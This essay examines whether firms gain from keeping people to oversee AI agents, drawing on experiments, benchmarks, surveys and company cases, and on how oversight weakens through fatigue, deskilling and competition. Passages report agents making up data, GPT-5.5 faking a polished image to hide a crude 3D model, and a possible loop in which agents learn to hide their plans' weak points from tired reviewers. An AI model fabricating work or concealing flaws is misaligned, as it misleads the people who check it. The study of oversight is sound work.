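Liability works better against harm from one firm's errors than against a risk that many firms create together. Suppose 1 per cent of outputs contain an error that costs the firm $1,000 and other people $9,000. A check that catches 60 per cent of errors saves an average of $60 per output, of which $6 goes to the firm. If the check costs $20 per output, the firm saves money by using it only if it has to bear more than a third of the $10,000 total. But if thousands of firms each add slightly to the risk of one large failure, nobody may be able to show whose agents caused it, and the firms responsible may not have enough money to pay for the damage.

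Pinter therefore also considers a charge on AI capacity, which firms would pay before any loss occurred. In an economy that makes software and consumer devices, more AI in the device sector can make software scarcer and more valuable. This draws the software agents back to useful work. In his numerical example, a small charge on the sector with heavy diversion raises welfare, while a charge on the other sector lowers it. Charging both raises welfare, but by less than charging only the first.

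## Whether firms with more people perform better

The calculations so far rest on assumed costs and error rates. Comparing real firms could test these calculations by showing whether firms with more people overseeing their agents earn more, do better work or last longer.

### The comparison that would answer the question

In an ideal study, researchers would take several hundred similar firms, give them the same agents and randomly assign some to employ more people than others. A few years later, they would compare the firms' profits, quality of work and survival rates. They would also record what the extra people did, since adding five salespeople tests something different from adding five reviewers.

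No published study appears to have compared the performance of firms with more and fewer people overseeing AI agents, even without random assignment. Among the nearest studies, *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) relates firms' exposure to AI to their job postings, which show hiring plans but not whether the firms that hired did well. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) asked managers how important it was for a person to review AI-generated results critically, and received ratings from 1,359 firms. The ratings show how much managers value review, which may differ from how much it helps their firms.

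One obstacle to comparing firms is the number needed. By a standard rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 × (σ ÷ δ)² firms, where σ is the standard deviation of the result and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. If profit margins have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, detecting a difference of 2 points requires about 400 firms in each group. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10 to 8 per cent requires more than 3,000 in each group.

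Few companies would let a researcher decide how many people they employ, but a company with many similar branches could run a smaller experiment itself. An insurer with 100 claims offices could give half of them an extra reviewer for a year and compare costs, complaints and delays. All the offices would use the same agents under the same rules, so neither could explain a difference in results. The experiment would not show whether extra reviewers help a firm survive.

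Simple comparisons of existing firms can make people look more valuable than they are, because a firm's performance also affects how many people it employs. A company whose new product sells well hires people to keep up, so its staff and profits rise together even if the new staff add little. Anthropic's rapid growth in both headcount and output could partly reflect this. A company that loses its largest customer may dismiss a third of its staff, buy agents to cover their work and still make a loss.

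Other differences have the opposite effect. A firm whose work is easy to automate may need few people and also earn high margins, which makes a small staff look like the cause of its success. Good managers also make the effect of staff size harder to isolate, because they may choose better agents, hire better people and find more customers.

Revenue per employee, a popular way to compare firms, is particularly misleading. Suppose a company with 50 employees and $10 million in revenue replaces 20 support staff, who cost $1.2 million a year, with a contractor who charges $1.3 million for the same work. Its revenue per employee rises from $200,000 to $333,000, but its profit falls by $100,000.

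A firm that judges itself by revenue per employee can also pass up a profitable hire. If ten people working with agents bring in $3 million, and an eleventh would bring in another $150,000 and cost $100,000, hiring her would add $50,000 to profit but lower revenue per employee from $300,000 to about $286,000.

### People and agents in teams

Experiments avoid these problems by assigning people at random, although they study teams instead of firms. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) had 2,234 people make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They paired each person with either another person or an AI agent, without saying which, and gave each pair 40 minutes to submit as many ads as it could. The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, could send messages, write copy, and choose or generate images, but only a person could submit an ad.

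People working with an agent submitted about 5.9 ads each, 50 per cent more than the roughly 3.9 submitted by each person in a human pair. But a human pair submitted more in total, about 7.8 ads, because it had two people. Replacing one of them with an agent therefore cut the team's output by a quarter and its labour by half.

Raters scored the text of the human-AI ads 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times and drew 7,546 clicks. The two kinds of team did not differ significantly in click-through rate, cost per click or how long people spent reading the report. The click-through rate of the human-AI ads was probably between 6 per cent lower and 4 per cent higher, which rules out a large difference.

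Based on these findings, a firm that gives each person an agent could make the same number of ads with a third less human labour. If it can sell more ads, it could instead keep all its staff and make 50% more.

However, nobody in the experiment worked alone. If a person alone would also have made 5.9 ads, the agent did not raise output, and the human pairs made fewer ads because they slowed each other down. Both members of a human pair had to confirm each ad, which may have delayed them. They were also strangers, and human pairs that had more friendly, personal conversation tended to produce more, so colleagues who already trust each other might do better.

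A second person may also add variety. Ads from human-AI teams were more alike than ads from human pairs, and the similarity was greater when people delegated more of the writing. This could hurt a firm that wants several distinct ideas to choose from, even if the average ad is good. Ju and Aral report that teams that kept their messages to the task did not have this problem, but people chose how they communicated, so the messages may not have caused the difference.

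*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by Dell'Acqua and a different group of colleagues, reports an experiment that did include people working alone. In it, 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble developed ideas for new products. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs of one commercial and one technical specialist, with or without an AI assistant. Experts then judged the ideas. The table gives the average gain in quality over people working alone without AI.

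| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 standard deviations |
| Two people | 0.24 standard deviations | 0.39 standard deviations |

Adding a second person improved quality by 0.24 standard deviations without AI, but by only 0.02 with it. The AI seems to have supplied some of what a colleague from another department would have. Without it, technical staff proposed mostly technical ideas and commercial staff mostly commercial ones, but with it both groups proposed a more balanced mix.

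Pairs with AI were more likely to produce ideas that ranked in the top tenth. For a company that launches one product out of a hundred proposals, the best idea matters more than the average one, so the second person could still be worth her salary. The experiment lasted a day and ended with proposals, so it didn't show which of them would have made money. It also used a chat assistant that waited for instructions. An agent might replace more of a colleague's work, or need more of her attention.

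### What agents deliver without people

Whether a firm needs people to help its agents depends partly on whether the agents can finish work to a professional standard by themselves. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents and people on the same tasks across several occupations. On the tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88 per cent less time. People charged an average of $24.79 a task, while agents built on two models cost $0.94 and $2.39. But the agents' work was of lower quality overall, and they sometimes made up data when they could not do part of a task.

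The price gap leaves room to pay for checking, but less than it seems to. Suppose a firm tries the dearer agent first, has someone check the result, and pays a person $24.79 to redo anything unacceptable. This saves money only if:

Cost of the check < share accepted × $24.79 − $2.39

If half the results are acceptable, the firm can spend up to $10 on each check. If a fifth are acceptable, it can spend about $2.60. If fewer than a tenth are acceptable, the agent is not worth trying even if checks are free.

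The Remote Labor Index measures what share of agents' work a paying client would accept. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours and cost over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $583 each. An agent receives the client's brief and files, works without help, and passes if human judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's.

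Scores have risen fast. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test and reported that the best agent passed 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later gave 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5, reached 41.3 per cent in Anthropic's comparisons of November 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8 per cent.

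This rise could change a firm's decision about whether to try an agent first. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. At a pass rate of 15.8 per cent, trying the agent first would save a firm an average of $92 per project in professional fees, less than the agent might cost. At 41.3 per cent, it would save $241. If the newer agent also spent $150, the remaining $91 would pay for nearly four hours of checking at the professionals' average rate of about $23 an hour. The calculation assumes that the agent succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects.

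Someone competent has to do that checking. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and compared the two versions as a client would. Human judges passed 6.25 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while the AI judge passed 17.9 per cent, so people must have rejected nearly two-thirds of the work the AI judge accepted. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the model to discover this, and AI judges often could not use the software.

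In the index, agents did not fail more often on projects that had taken professionals longer, so the results do not support giving agents the short jobs and keeping the long ones for people. Agents could finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

Even if agents scored highly on the index, which measures how often an agent can replace a freelancer, a firm would still need people to define and prepare the work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. Before an agent can begin, someone has worked out what the client wants, collected the files and written the brief.

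Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, tried agents on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65 per cent on the institute's marking scheme. An agent could meet about two-thirds of the requirements in every task and leave a person something to fix in all of them, so the score is not the share of tasks that were ready to use. Hong (2026) tested six models, including two newer ones, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

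Running a business is harder to test than completing a project, because mistakes accumulate and customers push back. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a Claude-based agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in a trial called Project Vend. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money. Customers talked the agent into discounts, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. When one customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold elsewhere for $15, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind.

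A second round of the trial, with newer models and better tools, mostly ended the losses. Anthropic credited much of this to procedures, such as requiring the agent to look up prices and delivery times before replying to a customer. Adding an AI manager helped little, because the manager granted far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused. The customers were mostly Anthropic employees who enjoyed testing the agent's limits, and today's models are considerably better, so the trial is a poor guide to how an AI shop would do now. It does show that an agent can be capable of doing each part of a job and still run the business badly.

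### Surveys and register data

Surveys of firms cover many more companies than any experiment, but they rarely measure how many people work with each agent. In *The state of AI in 2025*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 23 per cent of respondents worked for organisations that were scaling up agents somewhere in the business. Only 39 per cent reported that AI had affected operating profit at all. Meanwhile, global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

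The low share could mean that AI does little for profit or that firms need more time to reorganise around it. The share measures only how many firms benefit, so it would stay the same if those firms gained ten times as much. It is also based on managers' estimates, which may miss savings that firms have already passed on to customers because of competition.

In the same survey, McKinsey identified a small group of high performers, which attributed at least 5 per cent of their operating profit to AI and said they had gained significant value from it. These firms were more likely than others to have set rules for when a person must validate a model's output. This is evidence for organised human review, but such rules may reduce the number of people a firm needs, for example by sending them only high-risk outputs. The link may also arise because well-managed firms are more likely both to write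 rules and to profit from AI.

In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but over 80 per cent reported no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, with about half of the gain coming from higher output (up 0.8 per cent) and half from lower employment (down 0.7 per cent).

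Executives may not know what AI has changed, so official records are useful. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and linked their answers to government registers of earnings and hours. Users reported that AI chatbots saved them about 3 per cent of their working time, a little over an hour a week. Yet the registers showed no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and the data ruled out an average effect of more than about 2 per cent.

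Workers may have spent the time they saved on other tasks, or on checking what the chatbot wrote. The study covers chatbots in 2023 and 2024, before most firms had agents that could work alone for hours, so a similar study today could find something different. Denmark's registers would be a good source for studying whether firms with more people perform better, since they record both a firm's staff and its accounts. Researchers would only need to add data on how many agents each firm runs and who supervises them.

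### Firms that cut staff and firms that stayed small

Without such data, people tend to discuss a few famous companies. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, stopped most hiring in 2023 and let its staff shrink from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later. In early 2024 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and quality had suffered. Klarna then began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

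Klarna's experience doesn't firmly support either position, though supporters of both cite it. Its revenue grew while its staff shrank, which suggests that it could manage with fewer people, and its chief executive's admission suggests that it had gone too far in customer service. But Klarna had already dismissed a tenth of its staff in 2022, before it had an AI assistant, because investors had turned against unprofitable technology companies. Outside contractors employed many of its customer-service agents, so replacing them would have saved money without changing Klarna's headcount. The company also kept using the assistant alongside the people it recruited.

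Salesforce, which sells business software, made a larger cut. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that agents had let it reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, and that it had moved some of the affected employees to other jobs. But less than a year earlier, it had announced plans to hire 2,000 people to sell its AI products. The company judged that agents made support staff less valuable and salespeople more valuable. Salesforce sells the agents it used, so it benefits from telling customers that agents can save them staff.

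Very small firms are the most striking examples. Working alone, Maor Shlomo started Base44, a service that builds software from a written description. In June 2025, when the firm was roughly six months old and had eight employees, he sold it to the website company Wix for about $80 million. But Wix was paying for what it expected to do with the product, and it has thousands of employees to market and support it.

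One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a request to Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of its owner's time a month. A business that met this target would earn at least $5,000 per hour of human work. The agent considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell sales representatives which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. But producing a newsletter doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for it, and a competitor could ask the same model for the same product.

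These examples are a biased sample, because people hear about the small firms that succeed. Suppose 10,000 one-person firms start up with agents and 1 per cent succeed, while 1,000 ten-person firms start up and 5 per cent succeed. Newspapers could write about 100 successful one-person firms and only 50 larger ones, even though a larger firm was five times as likely to succeed. To learn whether staying small helped, a researcher would need to follow all 11,000 firms from the start.

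Even with the full count, which arrangement is better depends on the goal. In this example, the larger firms and the one-person firms each had 10,000 people in total, but the larger firms produced 50 successes and the one-person firms produced 100. An investor who backs one firm would prefer a larger one, while a government that wants as many successful firms as possible from its workforce might prefer one-person firms.

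### When another person is worth hiring

One view is that people are the scarce complement to agents. Competitors can rent the same agents for about the same price, so the agents alone give no firm a lasting advantage. It is much harder to copy employees who know what a particular customer wants or which figures in an old database are wrong. Agents let each of these people do more with what they know, so employing another becomes more profitable.

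Suppose an analyst costs $10,000 a month and can write 20 reports in that time that bring in $400 each. The firm would lose $2,000 a month by hiring her. With agents that cost $1,000 a month, she can direct and check 40 reports, which bring in $16,000. The firm now gains $5,000 a month by hiring her, so better technology has created a job in this case.

The opposing view is that people mostly add cost and delay. If the agents could produce the same 40 reports without the analyst, the firm would make $15,000 a month instead of $5,000, and customers would get the reports sooner. She might also lower the reports' quality if the agents' accuracy is above her break-even point. Ju and Aral take a moderate form of this view, suggesting that start-ups could use agents to increase output without a proportional increase in staff.

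The two positions make different assumptions about what happens when nobody directs or checks the agents. Current evidence suggests that the effect of removing a person from a task depends on whether anyone else remains. The best agent working alone still failed most projects on the Remote Labor Index, which favours keeping at least one person. At Procter & Gamble, a second person added almost nothing to the average quality of an idea once the first had AI. Because the tasks were different, these results are only weak evidence that the value of extra people falls quickly after the first.

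A second person is more likely to be worth paying for when she knows something the agent and her colleague don't, such as the clinical history that improved the radiologists' diagnoses. She is also valuable when a single error could be ruinous, or when one excellent result matters more than many good ones. She adds much less when a test suite can check the work, or when the firm can cheaply correct mistakes after a customer complains.

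Demand matters as much as quality. Suppose agents double what each person can produce, labour is the firm's only important cost, and competition forces the firm to halve its price. The number of people the firm needs then depends on how strongly sales respond to price (the price elasticity of demand).

| Elasticity of demand | Sales | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as many | 0.7 times as many |
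| 1 | 2 times as many | the same number |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as many | 1.4 times as many |

Demand for payroll work has an elasticity near zero, because a company will not pay its staff more often just because payroll gets cheaper to run. Demand for custom software may be highly elastic, since many small businesses would commission a program at half the price. A firm can face both kinds of demand at once, as Salesforce may have done when it cut support staff while planning to hire salespeople, and its total headcount would not show the difference.

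Some customers may also pay more to deal with a person, such as a lawyer who meets them or someone who answers a support line, even if that person is no more accurate than an AI agent. Klarna's decision to guarantee access to a person suggests that it thought its customers cared about this. Other customers would rather have an instant answer at midnight, and a firm that insists on human service is slower for them.

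A firm can test these conditions before it changes its staffing. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes measuring the reliability, oversight burden and operating cost of a particular combination of people and agents, instead of assuming that human review improves the outcome. A firm that did this with one, two and three people on the same kind of work would learn how much each additional person contributed. The results might not apply to another department or the next model.

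Firms that are unsure whether they still need experienced people have some reason to delay cuts, because they can dismiss them much faster than they can replace them. Suppose a company would spend $1 million over a year to keep ten people it may not need. If it dismisses them, there is a 30 per cent chance that the agents will perform poorly and that it will lose $5 million of business while it recruits and trains replacements. The expected loss is $1.5 million, so keeping them is cheaper, even though the agents will probably do well. If that chance fell below 20 per cent, dismissing them would be cheaper.

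## Whether oversight weakens as agents improve

A firm that keeps experienced people in case its agents perform poorly needs those people to stay good at the work. But as agents improve, people check less of their output and do less of the work themselves. Checking less can be sensible, because a check prevents fewer losses when errors are rare. However, people can also lose the ability to check, which is a problem the firm may not notice for a long time.

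Suppose a firm's agents write 1,000 reports a month and improve until only 20 are wrong. The firm now checks 300 at random, which contain about 6 of the errors. Reviewers who catch 60 per cent of errors correct three or four of them. If their catch rate has slipped to 20 per cent, they correct about one, and the firm could easily miss the difference. Then a faulty update makes 100 reports a month wrong, and the firm goes back to checking everything. Reviewers who still catch 60 per cent leave 40 wrong reports uncorrected, while those who now catch 20 per cent leave 80.

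The catch rate can also fall even if reviewers check just as well as before, because better agents stop making obvious errors. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, half obvious and half subtle, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious ones and 30 per cent of the subtle ones. They catch 60 per cent overall and miss 40 errors. If the agent stops making the obvious errors, the catch rate falls to 30 per cent, but reviewers miss only 35 errors.

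### Attention

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft flight decks, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described how automation can make people worse at supervising it. She argued that engineers who automate a plant leave the operator to watch the machine and do the tasks they could not automate. Even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. When something goes wrong, it is likely to be unusual, so the operator needs more skill than before but has had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems might need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in.

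Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They point partly to approval fatigue, in which people who are repeatedly asked for permission stop paying attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code accept 93 per cent of its requests. A careful user would also accept nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, so that figure alone does not show inattention.

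Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands is better evidence, because testers blocked a smaller share of the commands as a session went on. The test does not show whether the testers would have recovered by the next morning. If so, the breaks and shifts that Mitchell and colleagues recommend could solve much of the problem.

Bainbridge's operator has too little to do, while the Claude Code user has too many requests to read. An agent that asked only about risky actions would reduce the user's fatigue. But a user who got only two requests a day might no longer know enough about the agent's work to judge them, which would bring her closer to the operator's situation.

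Tired reviewers might also make the agents worse. Developers often train models on people's reactions to them, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that a careless approval can then count as a success. If reviewers quickly approve short, confident plans but question plans that list their own weak points, training could teach an agent to leave the weak points out, which would make its later plans harder to judge. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it.

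They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not show that people fail to adapt. Records of how people use agents are better evidence of whether they adapt.

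### Habit

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is the work an agent does between one instruction and the next.)

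Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. With experience, users therefore move from being in the loop to being on the loop. The Decoder is more sceptical, stressing that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

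The figures are as consistent with neglect as with monitoring. Someone who no longer approves actions can only object by interrupting, so some interruptions may replace refusals. Whether experienced users object more often overall than new users depends on how many requests each turn produces. If users who still approve by hand refuse 7 per cent of requests, and each turn produces one request, new users would refuse or interrupt about 11 times in 100 turns and experienced users about 13 times. With five requests per turn, the totals would be about 33 and 30.

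The interruption rate also depends on how often the agent goes wrong. If a new user's agent goes wrong in 10 per cent of turns and she interrupts half of those, she interrupts 5 per cent of all turns. If an experienced user gives her agent harder work, it might go wrong in 30 per cent of turns, and if she interrupts 9 per cent of all turns, she stops fewer than a third of its mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may be attempting more challenging tasks. Many interruptions are also unrelated to mistakes. By Claude's own classification, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent.

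From August to December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This fall in oversight looks justified, although Claude judged which tasks succeeded.

Data from other companies' agents are less reassuring. When an agent built on Anthropic's models used a tool for a simple task, such as editing a line of code, a person was involved in some way 87 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. People may be least involved in the work that is hardest to check, because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier used to measure involvement sometimes detected a person where there was none.

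Software is also unusually easy to supervise, as Anthropic notes, because people can test it before release. A lawyer who stops approving each step an agent takes may have no equivalent of a failed test to help her decide when to interrupt.

### Skill

Unlike attention, which can recover after a rest, skill may not. The best-known evidence that AI can weaken an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

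Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The doctors were experienced, so the result cannot be explained by beginners never having learned to search properly.

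However, the centres' workload also rose, from 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI. The doctors may therefore have been more rushed or seen different patients. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI, which is also below the original rate. Patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors' own searching may have become worse even with AI's help. The study could not separate these explanations, and it did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI before comparing their skills.

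Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI affects learning a new skill rather than losing an old one. They randomly assigned developers to complete coding tasks with or without an AI assistant, using a programming library that was new to them. On a quiz about the library afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*.

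The gap in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* is 0.74 standard deviations, but with only 52 participants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points. Shen and Tamkin found that AI impaired people's ability to read code and find faults in it, skills a reviewer needs, and did not make them significantly faster on average.

How participants used the assistant seems to have affected their quiz scores. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it generate the code scored below 40 per cent. But participants chose how to use it, and the more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions. They also took the quiz straight after a short task, so it cannot show how well either group would supervise an agent after a year in the job.

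Anthropic found the same worry among its staff in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), which drew on a survey of 132 engineers and researchers and 53 interviews. The report calls this a "paradox of supervision", because using Claude well requires the coding skills that people may lose by using it. These were employees' own impressions, and nobody tested whether their skills had declined. Some said they deliberately solved problems without Claude to stay in practice.

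Firms may also overestimate the problem if they assume a supervisor needs every skill that the agent replaces. Anthropic finds that in a typical Claude Code session, people make about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it, so they still practise planning but mostly stop practising execution. A supervisor may be able to do her job without remembering the exact syntax of a command, but she could struggle if she forgets how to trace a fault through a program.

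Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their own tasks without AI, much as Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift. If each uncorrected error in the example at the start of this section costs $1,000, and a faulty update causes one bad month every two years, keeping the catch rate at 60 per cent instead of letting it fall to 20 per cent would save about $48,000 a year. If the firm needs three people ready to check everything in a bad month, giving each of them half a day of practice a week, at $60 an hour, would cost about $36,000 a year. The practice would be worth paying for if it preserved all of the skill that would otherwise be lost, but not if it preserved only half.

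### Recruitment

Practice can maintain the skills of a firm's current staff, but the firm also needs people to replace them. In 1983, when former manual operators were supervising automated plants, Bainbridge warned that later operators would lack the skills this first generation had gained by running a plant by hand.

Catalini and colleagues call the modern version the missing junior loop. In their model, people gain expertise by doing routine work, so a firm that automates entry-level tasks also stops training future reviewers. The damage takes years to appear. Suppose a firm has 40 experienced reviewers, loses a tenth of them each year and replaces them with four juniors who have finished five years of training. If it halves its intake of juniors today, it will still have 40 reviewers in five years, but about 32 in ten and eventually 20.

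A firm short of reviewers could hire them from other firms, but not if those firms have all cut junior hiring too. Each firm also has some reason to leave training to its competitors, because a reviewer it trains may take a job elsewhere.

The people who remain may also help to replace themselves by turning what they know into data that trains an agent, which Catalini and colleagues call the codifier's curse. For example, an insurer might offer ten claims specialists $10,000 each to explain their past decisions, even though any three of them could teach the agent enough. A specialist who refuses gives up the money without protecting her job, so most will probably accept.

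The effect on oversight depends on how the firm uses the explanations. The firm could write automatic checks from them or use them to teach juniors, and either would make checking easier. The risk is that the law or the insurer's customers later change and nobody is left who can tell that the recorded decisions are out of date.

Catalini and colleagues also expect AI to help people learn faster through simulated practice. In a few weeks, a junior reviewer could work through 200 old contracts with known mistakes, although she might see only a handful of such mistakes in a year of ordinary work. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that she should try to find each mistake herself before asking the AI.

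Some evidence suggests that firms are already hiring fewer young people, as Anthropic has done in its technical teams. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This updated *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), their study of records from the payroll company ADP. The original study compared workers within the same firms, so a bad year for a whole company could not explain the gap. It also found that employment of older workers in the same occupations had held up, as one would expect if AI did junior work and experienced people checked it.

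But AI may not be the main cause. Technology companies began cutting back in 2022, when interest rates rose and they had more staff than they needed after the pandemic. ChatGPT appeared only in November of that year. Firms that need to save money often stop recruiting juniors before they dismiss anyone, so comparing workers within a firm does not fully rule out this explanation. Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, found no discernible disruption to overall US employment since ChatGPT's release. The Danish registers likewise showed no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. Job losses among young people in a few occupations could still be too small to show up in such broad figures.

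Whatever caused the gap, fewer young people in these jobs means fewer people learning them. If interest rates caused it, hiring may recover before the shortage of reviewers becomes serious, but if AI caused it, the gap would probably widen as agents improve further.

### Competition

A firm might understand all of this and still reduce its oversight because its competitors have. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument and describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI seizing power. Institutions serve people partly because they need workers, customers and voters, and they need people less as AI takes over these roles. Once AI makes better or faster decisions than people, firms that require human approval are at a disadvantage to firms that don't, so a manager who values oversight has to give it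 up or accept that the firm will shrink.

The argument is strongest where speed matters and errors take a long time to appear. If one advertising firm takes a day to have a person approve each campaign and its rival takes a minute, customers can see the difference at once, but they may not discover for months that the rival's campaigns contain more false claims. The argument is weaker where customers can recognise good oversight and will pay for it.

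A common objection is that people can still control a firm without making its everyday decisions, because shareholders can replace the directors and directors can change what the agents do. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that formal control is of little use to people who no longer understand the business. A board that learns about the firm only from the agents' reports may see no reason to intervene until the firm is in trouble. The objection is stronger if the board can consult trusted agents that have no stake in the firm's decisions.

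Competition would also take time to have this effect. A firm with slightly higher costs can survive for years if it has loyal customers or a good location. The argument remains a prediction without a study that compares such firms.

Work can move away from oversight even within one company. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence of dangerous cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning, or training by reward, fell by 59.2 per cent. Allocation to its other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. OpenAI says this is consistent with researchers moving some of their work to models that the restrictions did not cover. Doing so would not have been improper,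 but similar rules for one kind of agent could lead a firm's staff to use another.

### What restores oversight

Better agents also get more important work, which makes each remaining error more expensive and checking for it more valuable. Anthropic estimates from freelance prices that the value of the average Claude Code session rose 27 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026. If the loss from each error rose by the same percentage while agents halved their error rate, the value of a check would still fall by more than a third. But the loss from each error can rise much faster when a firm changes what an agent does, for instance by letting it make payments it previously only drafted.

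Agents also still need help with long tasks. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. By October, agents were doing more alone. In a November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts their estimated success rate on tasks of this length at 35 per cent, up from 13 per cent in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that this rate counts tasks agents completed without human intervention. It adds that part of the rise may be due to researchers becoming better at choosing what to delegate.

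People can have more work even when agents succeed more often, if they delegate more tasks. Of every 100 such tasks, agents failed to complete 87 on their own in March and 65 in October. If researchers delegated over a third more of these tasks in October than in March, the number that agents could not finish alone would have risen. Delegation probably did increase, because the median researcher's daily use of agents, measured at list prices, grew by 62 per cent between September and October, though some of that growth could have come from longer tasks or more expensive models.

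Agents also stop needing help with some tasks sooner than others. They succeeded on their own at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI's engineers are therefore likely to lose practice in monitoring first, and could become poor at noticing that a training run has gone wrong while still being good at writing the code.

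Agents' successes can also create checking work. On 6 October OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts after a sign error undermined an argument, and revised fourteen others. As agents get better at research, fewer people can check their results, so the checking depends more on those few.

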